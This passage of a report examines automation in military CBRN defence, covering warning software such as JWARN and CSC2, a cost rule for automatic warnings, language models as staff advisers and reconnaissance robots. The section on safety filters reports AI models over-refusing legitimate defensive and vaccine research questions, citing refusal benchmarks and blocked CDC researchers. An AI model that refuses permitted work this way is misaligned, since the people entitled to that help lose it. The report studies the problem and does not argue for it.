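The chemical officer can improve the estimate in ways that the software cannot alone. Suppose the software is considering three possible release points on the river line: the freight yard, a road junction and the riverbank. The readings from detectors 1 and 2 fit the freight yard best. The chance of those readings is 30% if the release was there, 20% if it was at the junction and 5% if it was at the riverbank. Detector 3's reading fits the junction best, with a chance of 10% for the freight yard, 60% for the junction and 30% for the riverbank. If the detectors' errors are independent,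 the software can use Bayes' rule to combine these chances with how probable each location was before the readings.

| What the software uses | Freight yard | Road junction | Riverbank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three detectors, with each location equally likely beforehand | 18% | 73% | 9% |
| The same, without detector 3 | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| All three detectors, with the freight yard 80% likely beforehand because soldiers saw shells land there | 64% | 32% | 4% |
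| The observed shelling, without detector 3 | 91% | 8% | 2% |

The first answer would have sent the reconnaissance platoon to the junction. Either of the officer's two contributions is enough to make the freight yard the leading explanation. But the officer needs a reason to distrust detector 3 other than its disagreement with the rest, such as a low battery or a failed self-test. If the officer removes every sensor that contradicts a favoured theory, the remaining readings will always seem to confirm it. Ruling out a location completely is also risky, because no later reading can raise a prior probability of zero.

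Third, the officer can add the local wind. Carion and colleagues in 2022 used forecasts with grid points 0.2 degrees apart, about 22 kilometres from north to south. A grid that coarse can miss a breeze that follows the river valley. The mechanic on the perimeter wrote down the wind when the alarm sounded, and that observation may be better than the forecast for the first few kilometres.

*Approximate Computational Approaches for Bayesian Sensor Placement in High Dimensions* (2017) describes a simulated accident in which most of the uncertainty about the release point disappeared in the first several updates. Later readings helped less, and measurement noise and approximations in the calculation always left some uncertainty. The wind and dispersion model came from the same simulation as the readings, so a real search would probably be harder.

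The wrong dispersion model can also make the software's estimates wrong. Ristic, Gunatilaka and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian likelihood-free localisation of a biochemical source using multiple dispersion models*, therefore compare several models. Their method simulates sensor readings for each combination of a guess about the source and a dispersion model, then keeps the combinations whose simulated readings are close to the real ones. It also doesn't need an exact formula for the sensors' errors, which is seldom known. They tested the method on two experimental datasets.

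A sudden release leaves less evidence because the wind can quickly carry the cloud past a detector. *Rapid Parameter Inference with Uncertainty Quantification for a Radiological Plume Source Identification* (2025) proposes training a neural network in advance to estimate the location and size of such a release in real time. Unlike the same team's earlier network, this one also estimates how uncertain its answer is. An officer needs to know that uncertainty to decide whether to send a platoon to one crossroads or search a whole valley.

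CT-Analyst can similarly trace a plume back from sensor readings to a likely source. Crabtree quotes one of its developers, who says the team is not aiming for an answer correct to the metre. A rough answer now is usually more useful than an exact one later to an emergency crew deciding which street to close.

### Ten kilometres, or about half an hour

A prediction protects people only if the warning reaches them before the cloud does. American forces have used the Joint Warning and Reporting Network (JWARN) to issue these warnings since before 2010. It automates the ATP-45 procedure by collecting alarms and observers' reports, drawing the hazard area, identifying the units inside it and generating the messages to warn them. A companion program, the Joint Effects Model (JEM), uses current weather and forecasts to draw more detailed plots.

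Schiaffino and Baker (2019) explain in *Smaller, faster bites streamline acquisition* that the services want different things from the two programs. An Army command post needs to know which ground its troops should avoid as they move, while an air base cannot move and needs to know which parts of it are affected. The Marine Corps at first left detailed modelling to a Pentagon agency to avoid training its own users, but later asked for JEM. Schiaffino and Baker both worked on JWARN, and they concede that the first version had a poor reputation in some circles for slow and costly development.

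In its 2010 entry *Joint Warning and Reporting Network (JWARN)*, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, found that JWARN operators could warn units 10 kilometres or more from the release in time for them to protect themselves. For units between 2.5 and 10 kilometres away, this ability was limited and depended on the weather. DOT&E judged the software not effective for warning at company level.

Travel time helps explain the 10-kilometre limit. At a wind speed of 5 metres per second, a cloud covers that distance in about 33 minutes.

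| Distance from the release | Wind of 2 m/s | Wind of 5 m/s | Wind of 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 17 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10 km | 83 minutes | 33 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 18 km | 150 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

Within that time, an observer has to report the attack, an operator has to enter the report and check the plot, an authorised person has to approve the warning, the message has to cross the network, and soldiers have to read it and put on their gear. The calculation is only one step, so a faster model may save little time. The maintenance company on the river line was two kilometres from the freight yard and had about seven minutes in such a wind. Its own detector and the mechanic's shout were the only warnings likely to reach it in time.

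In a laboratory test at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2013, DOT&E found that operators gave timely warning to only 42% of units closer than 10 kilometres, which was consistent with results from earlier versions of the software. Field tests in Texas and South Korea in 2013 and 2014 produced the same 10-kilometre finding. In a 2015 test at sea, the distance was 18 kilometres, and 10 of 47 warnings arrived too late because of ship network problems or slow transmission. DOT&E advised warning closer units by radio or chat. Its entries do not give wind speeds, so the longer distance at sea does not show that the software had become slower.

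### What the operators struggled with

The software could draw a plot quickly, but its operators still had to understand what was happening. In a Navy test in 2012, newly trained operators handled basic incidents well. DOT&E reported that when the attacks became more complex, the operators lost track of the situation and failed to send suitable warnings in time. In the Army's 2013 test, operators had similar trouble with several attacks at once and with information from more than one observer. Two reports of smoke a kilometre apart may describe one attack or two, and the warning depends on the operator's judgement. DOT&E attributed the problem to inadequate training and recommended computer-based exercises that ran from basic to advanced.

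Other difficulties came from connecting JWARN to the systems around it. When ships shut down e-mail to hide from an enemy, staff ashore had to retype each warning into an older text messaging system, which took time and risked mistakes. In the Texas field test of late 2013, the brigade's set-up was delayed by seven hours because there was no course for the people who installed the software. Operators' computers also made no sound when a warning arrived. The developers had added alerts by the Korean exercise in August 2014, and DOT&E reported that they worked.

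In the June 2016 test at Fort Hood, JWARN kept working on separate computers when battalions lost their connection to the brigade server, and operators could still write reports and draw basic plots. But according to DOT&E, they could not see the hazard plots and unit positions on one map. This matters to a human-machine team because the operator had no quick way to tell which units were in the predicted hazard area. A battalion is most likely to lose its connection in heavy fighting, when it also has the least time to compare two displays by hand.

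The version tested at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in early 2018 ran on a military cloud service, with separate computers as a backup. DOT&E found that it met, and in some cases exceeded, the requirement to warn downwind units in time. It also met the required 96% probability of completing a warning mission, and hostile cyber activity did not significantly affect those missions. DOT&E did not publish the distances or the share of warnings that arrived in time, so it is unclear whether the 2018 version could warn a company two kilometres away.

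### From JWARN to CSC2

The Pentagon is now building on both programs in CBRN Support to Command and Control (CSC2), the software that links sensors and automates warnings. *CSC2 Moves Full Speed Ahead on the Software Acquisition Pathway* (Hillman, 2024) describes a plan to put warning, reporting and hazard prediction in one interface and to keep the JEM and JWARN requirements that are still valid. If the interface also shows where friendly units are when a battalion is cut off, it will fix the main problem of 2016.

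CSC2 also aims to give commanders CBRN information even when they have no specialist. *CBRN Defense, Computer Software, and Command Decisions* (Burkhalter, 2023) reports that in a demonstration that August, the team sent sensor data from the field to the services' own map displays. Such information could help a small unit, but the unit would have no specialist to question the wind data or a doubtful detector reading. *Team Robins CBRN defense class* (Arce, 2026), for example, describes specialists at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia confirming the contaminated area on the ground before they map how the weather will affect it and advise the commander.

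On 6 June 2026, during an Army software event at Fort Carson, Colorado, engineers connected CSC2 to Lattice, the command-and-control software of the defence company Anduril. *CSC2 ‘Breaks Out’ at Historic Army Hackathon, Operation Jailbreak* (Danfelt, 2026) reports that they connected it to a Lattice node for air defence and that the link included CSC2's warning reports and advanced hazard prediction. Such a link could shorten the delay before the first report, because an air defence radar that tracks a missile to its point of impact could in principle give the hazard model a time and place before any soldier reports the strike by radio. Danfelt reports that the integration succeeded but gives no warning times. The Army planned further testing in Alabama and Maryland.

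No published test appears to compare CSC2 with manual plotting. The DOT&E entries on JWARN describe the software as replacing manual plots and messages, but they report no trial in which one team used the software and another used a map and a radio. Such a trial would need to give both teams the same attacks and record how long each warning took to reach the unit, how many endangered units each team missed and how many safe ones it sent into protective gear. The software's advantage may be modest for a single attack, since a trained soldier can fit a template by hand. It ought to be much larger when ten attacks come at once, but JWARN's operators lost track under those conditions in 2012 and 2013.

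### Warnings for people without masks

Even a perfect warning has limited value to people without protective equipment. *Building CBRN Crisis Ready Supply for Protection and Sustainment*, an August 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the United Kingdom treats CBRN readiness too much as a matter of sensors and models. It argues that how fast protective equipment and medicines reach people matters as much as how early the hazard is detected, and that supply is the greatest constraint on the country's ability to handle a large emergency.

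The argument is strongest for civilians, few of whom own a mask. A 33-minute warning is too short to bring them equipment from a warehouse an hour away. They can still use the warning to go indoors, shut windows and ventilation, or leave the cloud's path, but they need to have been told beforehand what to do. Police can also use it to close a road.

Soldiers usually carry masks but cannot spend a whole campaign at MOPP 4, so they need warnings to know when to suit up. Oversized hazard areas put more units into protective gear, which uses up suits and filters they may need the next day. Accurate plots therefore benefit an army with few spares more than one with plenty, provided the smaller hazard area still allows for a shift in the wind.

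## Which tasks are delegated and who has authority to decide

Software can draw the plot for a CBRN 3 warning, list the units inside it and write the message, but a person usually still has to approve the warning before it goes out. For a company two kilometres from the release, that approval can take up most of the time available. The case for removing the approval step depends on how much harm a wrong warning would do and on how much machines already do alone.

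### Four stages and three degrees of control

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that machines can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Hazard prediction software, for example, automates most of the analysis but leaves the choice of action to people.

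Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers judge automation first by how it affects users' workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of its errors. They also argued that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, as JWARN did for its operators.

People can keep three degrees of control over a machine's actions. They can approve each action before it happens, supervise the machine and let it act unless they veto the action, or delegate fully and learn of the action afterwards. Military writers often call these arrangements human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop.

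In practice, the differences between approving messages, vetoing them and setting the rule for sending them can disappear. An officer who is busy with three attacks and doesn't look at the screen for ten minutes has no real veto. An officer who approves every message without reading it may have less control than one who set the rule for sending them and can cancel any that look wrong.

| Task | Stage | What the machine does | Who decides |
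|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | All four | Measures the air and sounds the horn (documented practice) | Nobody; soldiers mask by drill (doctrine) |
| Identification | Analysing | Names the most likely substance (documented practice) | An operator, specialist or laboratory confirms it (documented practice) |
| Hazard plot | Analysing | Calculates and draws the area (documented practice) | Chemical officers judge the inputs and the result (doctrine) |
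| Warning | Choosing and acting | Lists the units at risk and writes the messages (documented practice); sends them under a preset rule (proposal) | An authorised person approves them (documented practice) |
| Protective posture | Choosing | Supplies readings and the plot (documented practice) | The commander, on the chemical officer's advice (doctrine) |
| Sampling | Choosing and acting | Launches a drone towards a cloud (documented in a 2018 test); ranks places to sample (proposal) | The commander decides which places justify the risk (doctrine) |
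| Decontamination | Choosing and acting | Shows where contamination remains (documented practice) | The commander decides when to pull vehicles out (doctrine) |
| Stand-down | Choosing | Shows whether readings have fallen (documented practice); points out conflicting evidence (proposal) | The commander (doctrine) |

Sounding the detector's alarm is the only task that armies routinely delegate to a machine through all four stages. They can do so because troops can mask in seconds and an officer can soon order them to unmask. An automatic warning would in effect sound that alarm for units several kilometres away, many of which the cloud would never reach.

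Two public descriptions of warning software do not make clear whether a person has to release a message before it is sent. The Army's acquisition magazine describes CSC2 as issuing hazard warnings automatically. *SitaWare CBRN module*, from the software company Systematic, advertises a product that distributes CBRN reports and warnings as they become available.

### The argument for automatic warnings

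The argument has three premises:

1. The hazard reaches troops before a person can confirm the alarm.
2. A missed warning costs more than a false one.
3. The alarm is reliable enough to act on.

If all three hold, the software should send the warning without waiting for approval.

The first premise holds near the release but weakens with distance. In a wind of 5 metres per second, a cloud from the freight yard reaches the maintenance company in about seven minutes. If an officer spends four minutes checking the alarm, less than three remain for sending the message, reading it and masking. For a unit 10 kilometres away, the same check takes four of the 33 minutes available. Automatic approval would also leave other delays in place, such as the slow ship networks in the 2015 test at sea.

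The case for delegating a decision also depends on the type of hazard. *CBRNE Readiness in the Age of Edge Decision-Making*, a 2025 conference address on defence against CBRN and explosive threats, gives the spread of an airborne biological agent and the detonation of a radiological device as two cases in which seconds matter. The radiological device is the better example because a radiation meter responds at once. With a biological agent, acting within seconds means trusting an unreliable particle sensor, and the few minutes the officer takes add little to the hours a laboratory needs.

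The second premise is usually true of an order to mask, since breathing a nerve agent can kill. But the decision depends on how much more a missed warning costs. Let p be the probability that a hazard is present. The expected cost of warning is (1 − p) × the cost of a false warning, and the expected cost of silence is p × the cost of a missed warning. Warning is the cheaper choice when

p > cost of a false warning ÷ (cost of a false warning + cost of a missed warning)

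The threshold for warning depends only on how many times worse a missed warning is than a false one. If it is 50 times worse, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%.

Missing a warning does only as much harm as the warning would have prevented, which is less if warnings often arrive late. If only 42% arrive in time, as for the closer units in JWARN's 2013 laboratory test, the figure of 50 falls to 21 and the threshold rises to about 4.5%.

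With a 2% threshold, the third premise fails for the detector from the earlier examples when a hazard is present in 1 hour out of 10,000, because only 0.9% of its alarms are then real. Acting on about 101 alarms would mean a loss of 100 from false warnings to prevent a loss of 50. The alarm meets the threshold when the base rate rises above about 1 in 4,750. It also does so if a second, independent detector alarms, but if the second detector shares half of the first one's false alarms, the probability that the hazard is real is still only 1.7%.

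Whether an alarm is reliable enough depends on the threat and the other sensors as well as the detector. Reliability can also change with a software update, as the AVCAD's did, so anyone who delegates warnings to software would need to recheck the threshold after each update.

### What a human check is worth

Even if an alarm passes the threshold, a person might improve the decision by checking it first. Suppose an officer's check, like the classifier at the border crossing, removes 90% of false alarms but dismisses 2% of real ones. The table uses the same detector and the same costs of 1 and 50.

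| Base rate per hour | Cost per 1,000 alarms if software sends every warning | Cost per 1,000 alarms if an officer checks first, with no delay | Share of real warnings that could arrive too late before checking became the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 991 | 108 | Any share |
| 1 in 1,000 | 913 | 178 | About 17% |
| 1 in 20 | 167 | 850 | None |

The officer's check is well worth having when attacks are unlikely, because it removes many false warnings and there is rarely a real one to dismiss. When intelligence points to an attack, it is harmful on balance even if it takes no time, because the few real warnings the officer wrongly dismisses do more harm than all the false ones. These figures are illustrative, and a real officer would probably dismiss fewer alarms when expecting an attack.

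This suggests that a commander could vary how much to delegate to software. When an attack seems unlikely, a person would approve each warning. When one seems likely, software could automatically send units close to the release an instruction to mask at once, while an officer still approved warnings to units further away and any order to put on full suits. If the harm from wearing suits unnecessarily is set at 10 instead of 1, the threshold for ordering them is about 17%.

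### How false warnings change the costs

The rule treats each warning as separate, but soldiers remember earlier ones. Suppose one real attack is still to come, and each false warning lowers by two percentage points the share of soldiers who will put on masks when it comes. Since a missed warning counts as a loss of 50, each false warning adds a loss of 1. This doubles a false warning's total loss from 1 to 2 and raises the threshold from 2% to 3.8%.

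If half the soldiers already ignore warnings, a real one prevents only half as much harm. The harm from a missed warning therefore falls to 25, and the threshold rises again, to 7.4%. A headquarters that forwarded every false alarm from 100 of the detectors in the example would send 24 false warnings a day. On these assumptions, its soldiers' compliance would fall by about half in a day. Trust is unlikely to fall so regularly in practice, but the soldiers who switched off their alarms in 1991 show that it does fall.

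Raising the alarm threshold protects trust but increases the number of missed hazards. Sending each warning to fewer units, and telling them promptly when an alarm proves false, may protect trust with fewer missed hazards.

### The 2016 concept and the proposals of 2026

In 2016, Frank D. Chapman proposed much wider delegation in *Multi-Domain Cognitive Analysis Sensor Environment*, an article in Army Chemical Review, the U.S. Army's professional journal for CBRN specialists. He proposed linking sensors on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace to map the terrain and track vehicles and missiles as well as CBRN hazards. Collection nodes would pass the data to several levels of command, where software would combine it, check its accuracy and recommend automated or manual decisions.

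In the last step, the system would warn soldiers and cue other systems to carry out "predefined actions without human intervention". It could instead alert people and wait for them to acknowledge and act, so the concept allowed both full delegation and human approval. "Predefined actions" is broad enough to include closing a ventilation duct, but the plan also tied the sensors to targeting, where a mistaken action could kill people. The concept never became doctrine. Army Chemical Review presents the article as a way to encourage ideas among soldiers, developers and programme managers.

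The 2025 conference address takes a similar position but sets more conditions. It favours letting systems act before a person reviews the decision, within limits people set in advance. The software would have to comply with legal and ethical rules and record an auditable explanation for each alert or action. The address offers the American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a model, crediting AI with cutting decision cycles from hours to minutes. The bombing is weak evidence for CBRN defence because the attackers chose the time and the targets, whereas a chemical officer has to work out from a few doubtful readings whether an attack has happened.

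In *Artificial Intelligence Supported Field Recognition of Biological, Chemical and Environmental Threats*, Jędrasiak (2026) proposes that software should rank places to investigate, draft reports and show what information is missing, while people keep every decision on warning, sampling, isolation, evacuation and stand-down. Jędrasiak's main reason for this division is that war destroys sensors, delays data and changes the normal conditions against which software looks for anomalies.

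The proposal sets out steps for escalation, which services would write into their procedures before an incident:

| State of the evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Weak or unverified | Observe and check the data |
| Fits the weather and known industrial sites | Alert staff and run a cautious hazard model |
| Supported by images, sensor readings or repeated independent reports | Send unmanned reconnaissance and take targeted samples |
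| Confirmed by field measurements, a laboratory or matching medical cases | Warn the public, isolate the area and send in specialists |
| Contradicted by verified measurements | Stand down, but keep the record |

These steps suit an incident in which officials may have to evacuate a district, but they are a poor fit for the river line. A sensor reading there would lead to reconnaissance, and a warning would follow only after confirmation, when the cloud could already have passed the maintenance company. Under the cost rule, waiting for near certainty makes sense only when a false warning does much more harm than a few minutes in a mask.

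Samuels lets radar and lidar direct other sensors but keeps CBRN professionals responsible for applying these tools and informing the commander. Both sides accept that one machine may cue another to collect information, so the disagreement between 2016 and 2026 is mostly about actions that affect troops or the public.

Neither side's argument is based on a trial. Jędrasiak drew on 56 sources, selected from 379 records, and claims no measured benefit for any of the methods. He proposes metrics for exercises, including the time from first signal to alert, the missed-event rate and the reduction in responders' exposure. He also recommends deliberately testing the system with missing, late and false data, such as an outdated list of chemical stores or a false social media report.

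### Who answers for a delegated decision

Responsibility is clear enough when an officer recommends MOPP 4 and the commander orders it, but less clear when software mistakenly sends a battalion into suits and soldiers collapse from the heat. In a 2024 concept note published by the UK government, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle wrote that it was unclear who takes responsibility for the results of an AI model's errors. One reason is that even a model's designers may be unable to explain how it reached a particular output.

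The commander could authorise the rule in advance, in an order stating which alarms may trigger a warning, which units receive it and when the authority lapses. The commander would then be responsible for the rule, the chemical officer for the estimate of the base rate, and the developers for whether the software does what they promised. The commander would also decide whether the ratio of 1 to 50 is right, since it is a judgement about soldiers' lives and the mission. Otherwise, a programmer would make that judgement by choosing a default threshold.

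Such an order would be hard to review without good records. Jędrasiak wants every alert logged with the data, the software version, the stated confidence and uncertainty, the operator's identity, any checks and the command decision. Reviewers could use that log, which the investigators of the 1991 alarms lacked, to tell whether an error came from a bad reading, a bad rule or a bad judgement.

Keeping a person in charge also requires that person to practise. Gulliford reports that CBRN training became optional as part of a wider cut in mandatory annual requirements, from 27 to 16. A commander can accept the risk of less training, but an officer who has not judged an alarm for two years is a weaker safeguard than their formal role implies.

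### Language models as staff advisers

Little has been published on language models in CBRN staff work. The tests and reports of 2025 and 2026 cover civilian chemical emergencies or general military planning. No published trial appears to show a model drafting a CBRN 1 report from a real observer's account or advising a chemical officer during an exercise.

The closest test is civilian. Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta (2025), in *ChEmREF*, examined six models on the work of firefighters and others who respond to chemical accidents. These crews rely on a printed guidebook of about 400 pages. The researchers drew on its list of 1,035 hazardous materials and set three tasks:

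| Task | How the researchers scored it | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Convert between a chemical's everyday names, codes and formulas | Exact match | 97.2% between technical notations; 68.0% when everyday names were involved |
| Recommend a response, such as protective clothing or first aid | Another language model compared the answer with the guidebook and gave 0, half or full marks | 52.7% |
| Answer 865 multiple-choice questions from safety and certification quizzes | Share correct | 63.9% |

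The 52.7% is an average mark, so it doesn't mean that about half the recommendations were safe to follow. The models did particularly badly on numbers, often leaving out a distance or time or giving one that was far too large. The best of them, GPT-4o, missed the guidebook's figures by an average of twice the correct value. If the guidebook gives 100 metres, for example, the model could answer 300. An oversized cordon is safer than one that is too small, but it can close a hospital or send crews to evacuate the wrong streets first.

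The models did better on workplace safety than on CBRN and chemical safety. Extra training in a related field didn't reliably help. A medical model came close to GPT-4o overall, while one trained on chemistry had by far the largest errors on quantities. Models could also do well at one task and badly at another. Phi-4 had the best score for technical notation but the worst for recommendations (25.2%).

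These results are weak evidence about current models, because GPT-4o came out in 2024 and much stronger models have followed. The tested models also answered from memory, while a practical assistant could look up the guidebook page and quote it. Repeating the test with a current model that has access to the guidebook would show whether the remaining errors come from missing knowledge or from misreading the incident.

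An older European prototype found existing documents but did not write any. This is safer because an investigator can often see that a document is the wrong one, whereas an error in a fluent summary is easier to miss. *A Virtual Environment with Multi-Robot Navigation, Analytics, and Decision Support* (Smyth, Fennell and colleagues, 2018) describes the software, which was built for investigators at CBRN crime scenes. As drones sent back images and readings, it updated the probability of each type of threat and reordered the relevant procedures. Damaged plants, for instance, could indicate radiation or a chemical, and a later radiation reading would help to show which. The team had tested the system only in a simulated accident involving a train carrying radioactive material.

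According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division introduced AI into all its staff sections. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, found that language models were poor at reasoning about three-dimensional space and at developing courses of action. The spatial weakness would matter in CBRN work because a chemical officer's advice is largely about space, such as which side of a ridge the gas will follow or which road avoids it.

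The U.S. Army War College's *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* describes a similar problem with a staff assistant called Donovan. When asked how long a unit would need to move, Donovan guessed from its database instead of calculating. Developers can avoid some of these errors by having the language model pass the calculation to a route planner or a dispersion model and report the result. The officer would still need to see which inputs the language model passed on.

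Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes experiments at Fort Irwin, California, with COA-GPT, a general planning tool that helps soldiers and leaders work together. The Army still classes the tool as experimental.

The best-documented uses of AI involve text that people have time to review. DefenseScoop reports that Army doctrine writers use language models for drafting and ideas. One writer kept only one sentence from three generated paragraphs but found it very useful. In CBRN defence, the articles by Samuels and Gulliford both carry notices that their editors used AI tools and that officials then reviewed the text. Mistakes in an article are less dangerous than a wrong grid reference in a warning, which can send a company into the hazard cloud.

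An article on the Protection Professional Bulletin website proposes the "Dragon Cave", a central store of CBRN mission plans that would bring AI closer to operations. Units would send back data from their missions, a model would learn from it and suggest better templates, and the Army's CBRN School would approve them before other units could download them. The School could review templates without the time pressure of an incident, though an approved template could still be wrong for a particular location.

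Jędrasiak proposes separate modules to sort incoming reports, fix locations, retrieve checklists, watch sensors, draft briefings and keep the log. Staff could then switch off a faulty module without losing the rest. The drafting module would have to separate facts from assumptions and show its sources. In Jędrasiak's example, a briefing that reports a probable chlorine release with high confidence is dangerous unless the officer can also see which sensor it relies on and whether anyone has checked the site. Jędrasiak also recommends that services organise their data and responsibilities before they buy an AI platform.

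### Filters that block defensive questions

Companies that make language models add filters to stop people from using the models to develop CBRN weapons. Questions about defence often contain the same words as questions about building weapons. A chemical officer may need to know how long a substance stays dangerous on a road, or what symptoms a medic should expect. A filter that checks only the question may be unable to distinguish the officer from an attacker.

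Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns users that the Claude model's CBRN filters may flag normal content by mistake, but it gives no rate for these errors. Such a filter is a kind of detector, so the base rate matters here too. If very few users have harmful aims, even a filter that rarely errs may stop more legitimate questions than dangerous ones. Its designers may still accept this because they consider a missed weapons request far worse than a frustrated user.

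Most of the evidence comes from biology. *RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, 2026) tested 19 leading models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about biological research. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, depending on the model. Some prompts were deliberately risky, so the higher figure includes refusals that were not mistakes. Three models also failed to refuse a separate set of questions that they should have refused. An organisation that changes its model could therefore find that the new one refuses questions the old one answered during staff training.

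The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the U.S. public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. This is the closest to an operational case, but the report is second-hand and doesn't include the researchers' questions or the length of the delay. In *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a scientist describes running into safeguards while using three AI systems to design a vaccine against Lassa fever, after the Nigerian government called for one.

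A military affiliation may not make an AI company more willing to help with a request. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη και βιολογικά όπλα* (2026), a Greek news report, describes how Anthropic blocked a request for help with a funding proposal on the chikungunya virus. The work could have served vaccine research, but its planned location at a military research institute added to the company's concern. Anthropic did not claim that the researchers wanted a weapon, but it could not establish their purpose.

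*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking who the user is when a question is neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (2026) applies the same idea in a test of 52 models. The test includes questions that models should refuse to answer for anyone, 149 that they should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 harmless ones that they should always answer. Armies are well placed to verify their own staff, but the model's supplier would still have to decide which questions a verified chemical officer may ask.

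None of these sources measures how often filters block routine questions from CBRN defenders. An army could easily measure this by asking each model it considers buying a few hundred questions from its own training courses. Until it does, a chemical officer would be unwise to go into the field without the printed manual.

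## Robots for reconnaissance and decontamination, and the crews that run them

Armies are most willing to delegate work to a machine when the alternative is sending a soldier into the hazard. On the river line, the reconnaissance platoon has to survey the roads around a freight yard that may be leaking toxic gas. A robot could do some of the driving and measuring while its crew stayed upwind. Someone still has to operate the robot, though, and in one German exercise the work exhausted the operators.

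### What distance buys

The gain in safety is easiest to calculate for radiation. The dose rate from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so ten minutes at one metre gives the same dose as nearly 17 hours at ten metres. With a chemical cloud, direction matters as much as distance, so a crew a few hundred metres upwind may be safer than one several kilometres downwind.

A robot can also keep working where a person in a suit would soon overheat, but its battery limits how long. Sedláčková (2025), in *Role of Uncrewed Vehicles in CBRN Defence*, describes a 340-kilogram prototype that researchers built for the German armed forces, with a range of about 3,000 metres, a top speed of 4 metres per second and a battery that lasted about 30 minutes. At the edge of its range, the trip out and back would take 25 minutes at top speed, leaving 5 for measurements. A diesel generator extended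 the running time to about 90 minutes, which would leave about 65 for measurements. The crew could then refuel the robot and send it straight out again, which would be unsafe for a soldier who had just spent an hour in a suit.

Robots can also start sooner than people, who have to put on protective equipment and set up a place to decontaminate themselves before they enter a contaminated area. A drone can send back readings while they are still getting ready.

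A photograph may be the most useful thing a robot sends back. Sedláčková recounts research at Disaster City, an American training site, where two small drones flew over a simulated chemical train derailment. The 17 participating specialists worried less about flight time than about whether the cameras were sharp enough to make labels and warning placards legible. On the river line, the chemical officer could learn more from a legible placard on a ruptured tank wagon than from another perimeter alarm.

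Working at a distance also has drawbacks. The robot comes back contaminated, so someone has to clean it or abandon it. Strong radiation can disable its electronics, and Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues warn in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) that a broken-down robot may block the way for the next one.

More than 60% of the NATO nations that replied to a May 2024 survey did not use uncrewed vehicles for CBRN tasks, according to Sedláčková. Those that did mostly used drones and ground robots to look for chemical agents or radioactive material.

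### One drone flight under three kinds of control

Officials and manufacturers use the word "autonomous" loosely. Suppose the brigade sends a drone to the freight yard to survey the gas and bring back a sample. The operator could control the flight in three ways.

| Step | Remote control | Semi-autonomy | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | The operator flies the drone off the ground | The operator gives the order and the drone takes off by itself | An alarm launches the drone under a rule that people set earlier |
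| Flight to the yard | The operator steers by camera | The drone follows the operator's route and avoids obstacles | The drone plans its own route |
| Survey | The operator watches the readings and chooses each turn | The drone flies a search pattern that the operator drew on the map | The drone uses its readings to decide where to look next |
| Sample | The operator picks the spot and works the sampler | The drone suggests a spot, and the operator approves or moves it | The drone picks the spot and takes the sample |
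| Lost radio link | The operator loses control, though a safety routine may bring the drone back | The drone finishes its programmed route or returns | The drone continues the mission and reports when it can |

Flights often mix these modes. The lidar system that the Army tested at Fort Leonard Wood in 2018 launched a drone without an operator, and the drone then tracked the smoke by itself. An operator could also let a drone fly itself to the yard and then choose the sampling point.

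Sampling is a sensible step to keep under human control. If a drone can carry only one sample and takes it from the wrong puddle, the flight is wasted and the laboratory may spend hours analysing rainwater. But human control requires a working radio link when the operator has to decide. If the enemy is jamming the link, the operator may have to either accept a sample that nobody approved or go without one.

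### The American drone programme

The Pentagon's programme for putting these sensors on drones and ground vehicles is CBRN Sensor Integration on Robotic Platforms (CSIRP). *Autonomy in Action* (Nino, 2025) describes CSIRP's version of the SkyRaider, a drone that carries a JCAD chemical detector and can show hazards on soldiers' maps. The SkyRaider can fly beyond the operator's line of sight, steer around obstacles and complete a programmed mission even if it loses satellite navigation or its radio link. These abilities are mostly semi-autonomy as the table defines it. CSIRP is still developing the software that would let the drone search for a chemical hazard by itself.

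The programme aims to reduce soldiers' exposure and speed up detection and warning. Its engineers have written software that passes the readings to CSC2, the command software that issues warnings. They have also written algorithms that let several unmanned systems relay messages to one another and to people. Mark Colgan, the lead systems engineer, told Nino that soldiers can now skip some of the work of suiting up and cleaning their gear, and get the same results faster. The article contains no measurements to support this. Its main example, in which a platoon leader sends a SkyRaider to map the gas from a missile strike, is imagined.

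Army researchers have also fitted chemical sensors to the Black Hornet, a drone that fits in one hand. The Army tested the prototypes by having CBRN specialists learn to fly them and steer them into tents in a simulated scenario, according to Soldier Systems Daily. Soldiers also had a CBRN drone for troops on foot at the September 2025 Aberdeen exercise, as a photograph in Nino shows.

CBRN Surveillance as a Service, a European project led by Austria, comes closer to the two-way exchange that makes a human-machine team. It puts sensors on drones and ground robots and sends the readings to several armies' command systems. According to Sedláčková, its software predicts the hazard area after a release and recalculates it once the robots have surveyed the ground. An officer could then use the new plot to decide where to send the robots next. The project held its fourth field test in April 2024.

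### A squad to do a platoon's washing

Decontamination takes a lot of labour and water, and crews work in protective suits beside contaminated vehicles. The U.S. Army wants robots to take over much of this work. Military Times reports that the Army asked companies for information on an Autonomous Decontamination System, with replies due by 20 February 2026. The Army wants a squad to be able to do the decontamination that now takes a platoon. An American squad usually has about nine soldiers and a platoon has three or four squads, so this would require a third or a quarter of the people.

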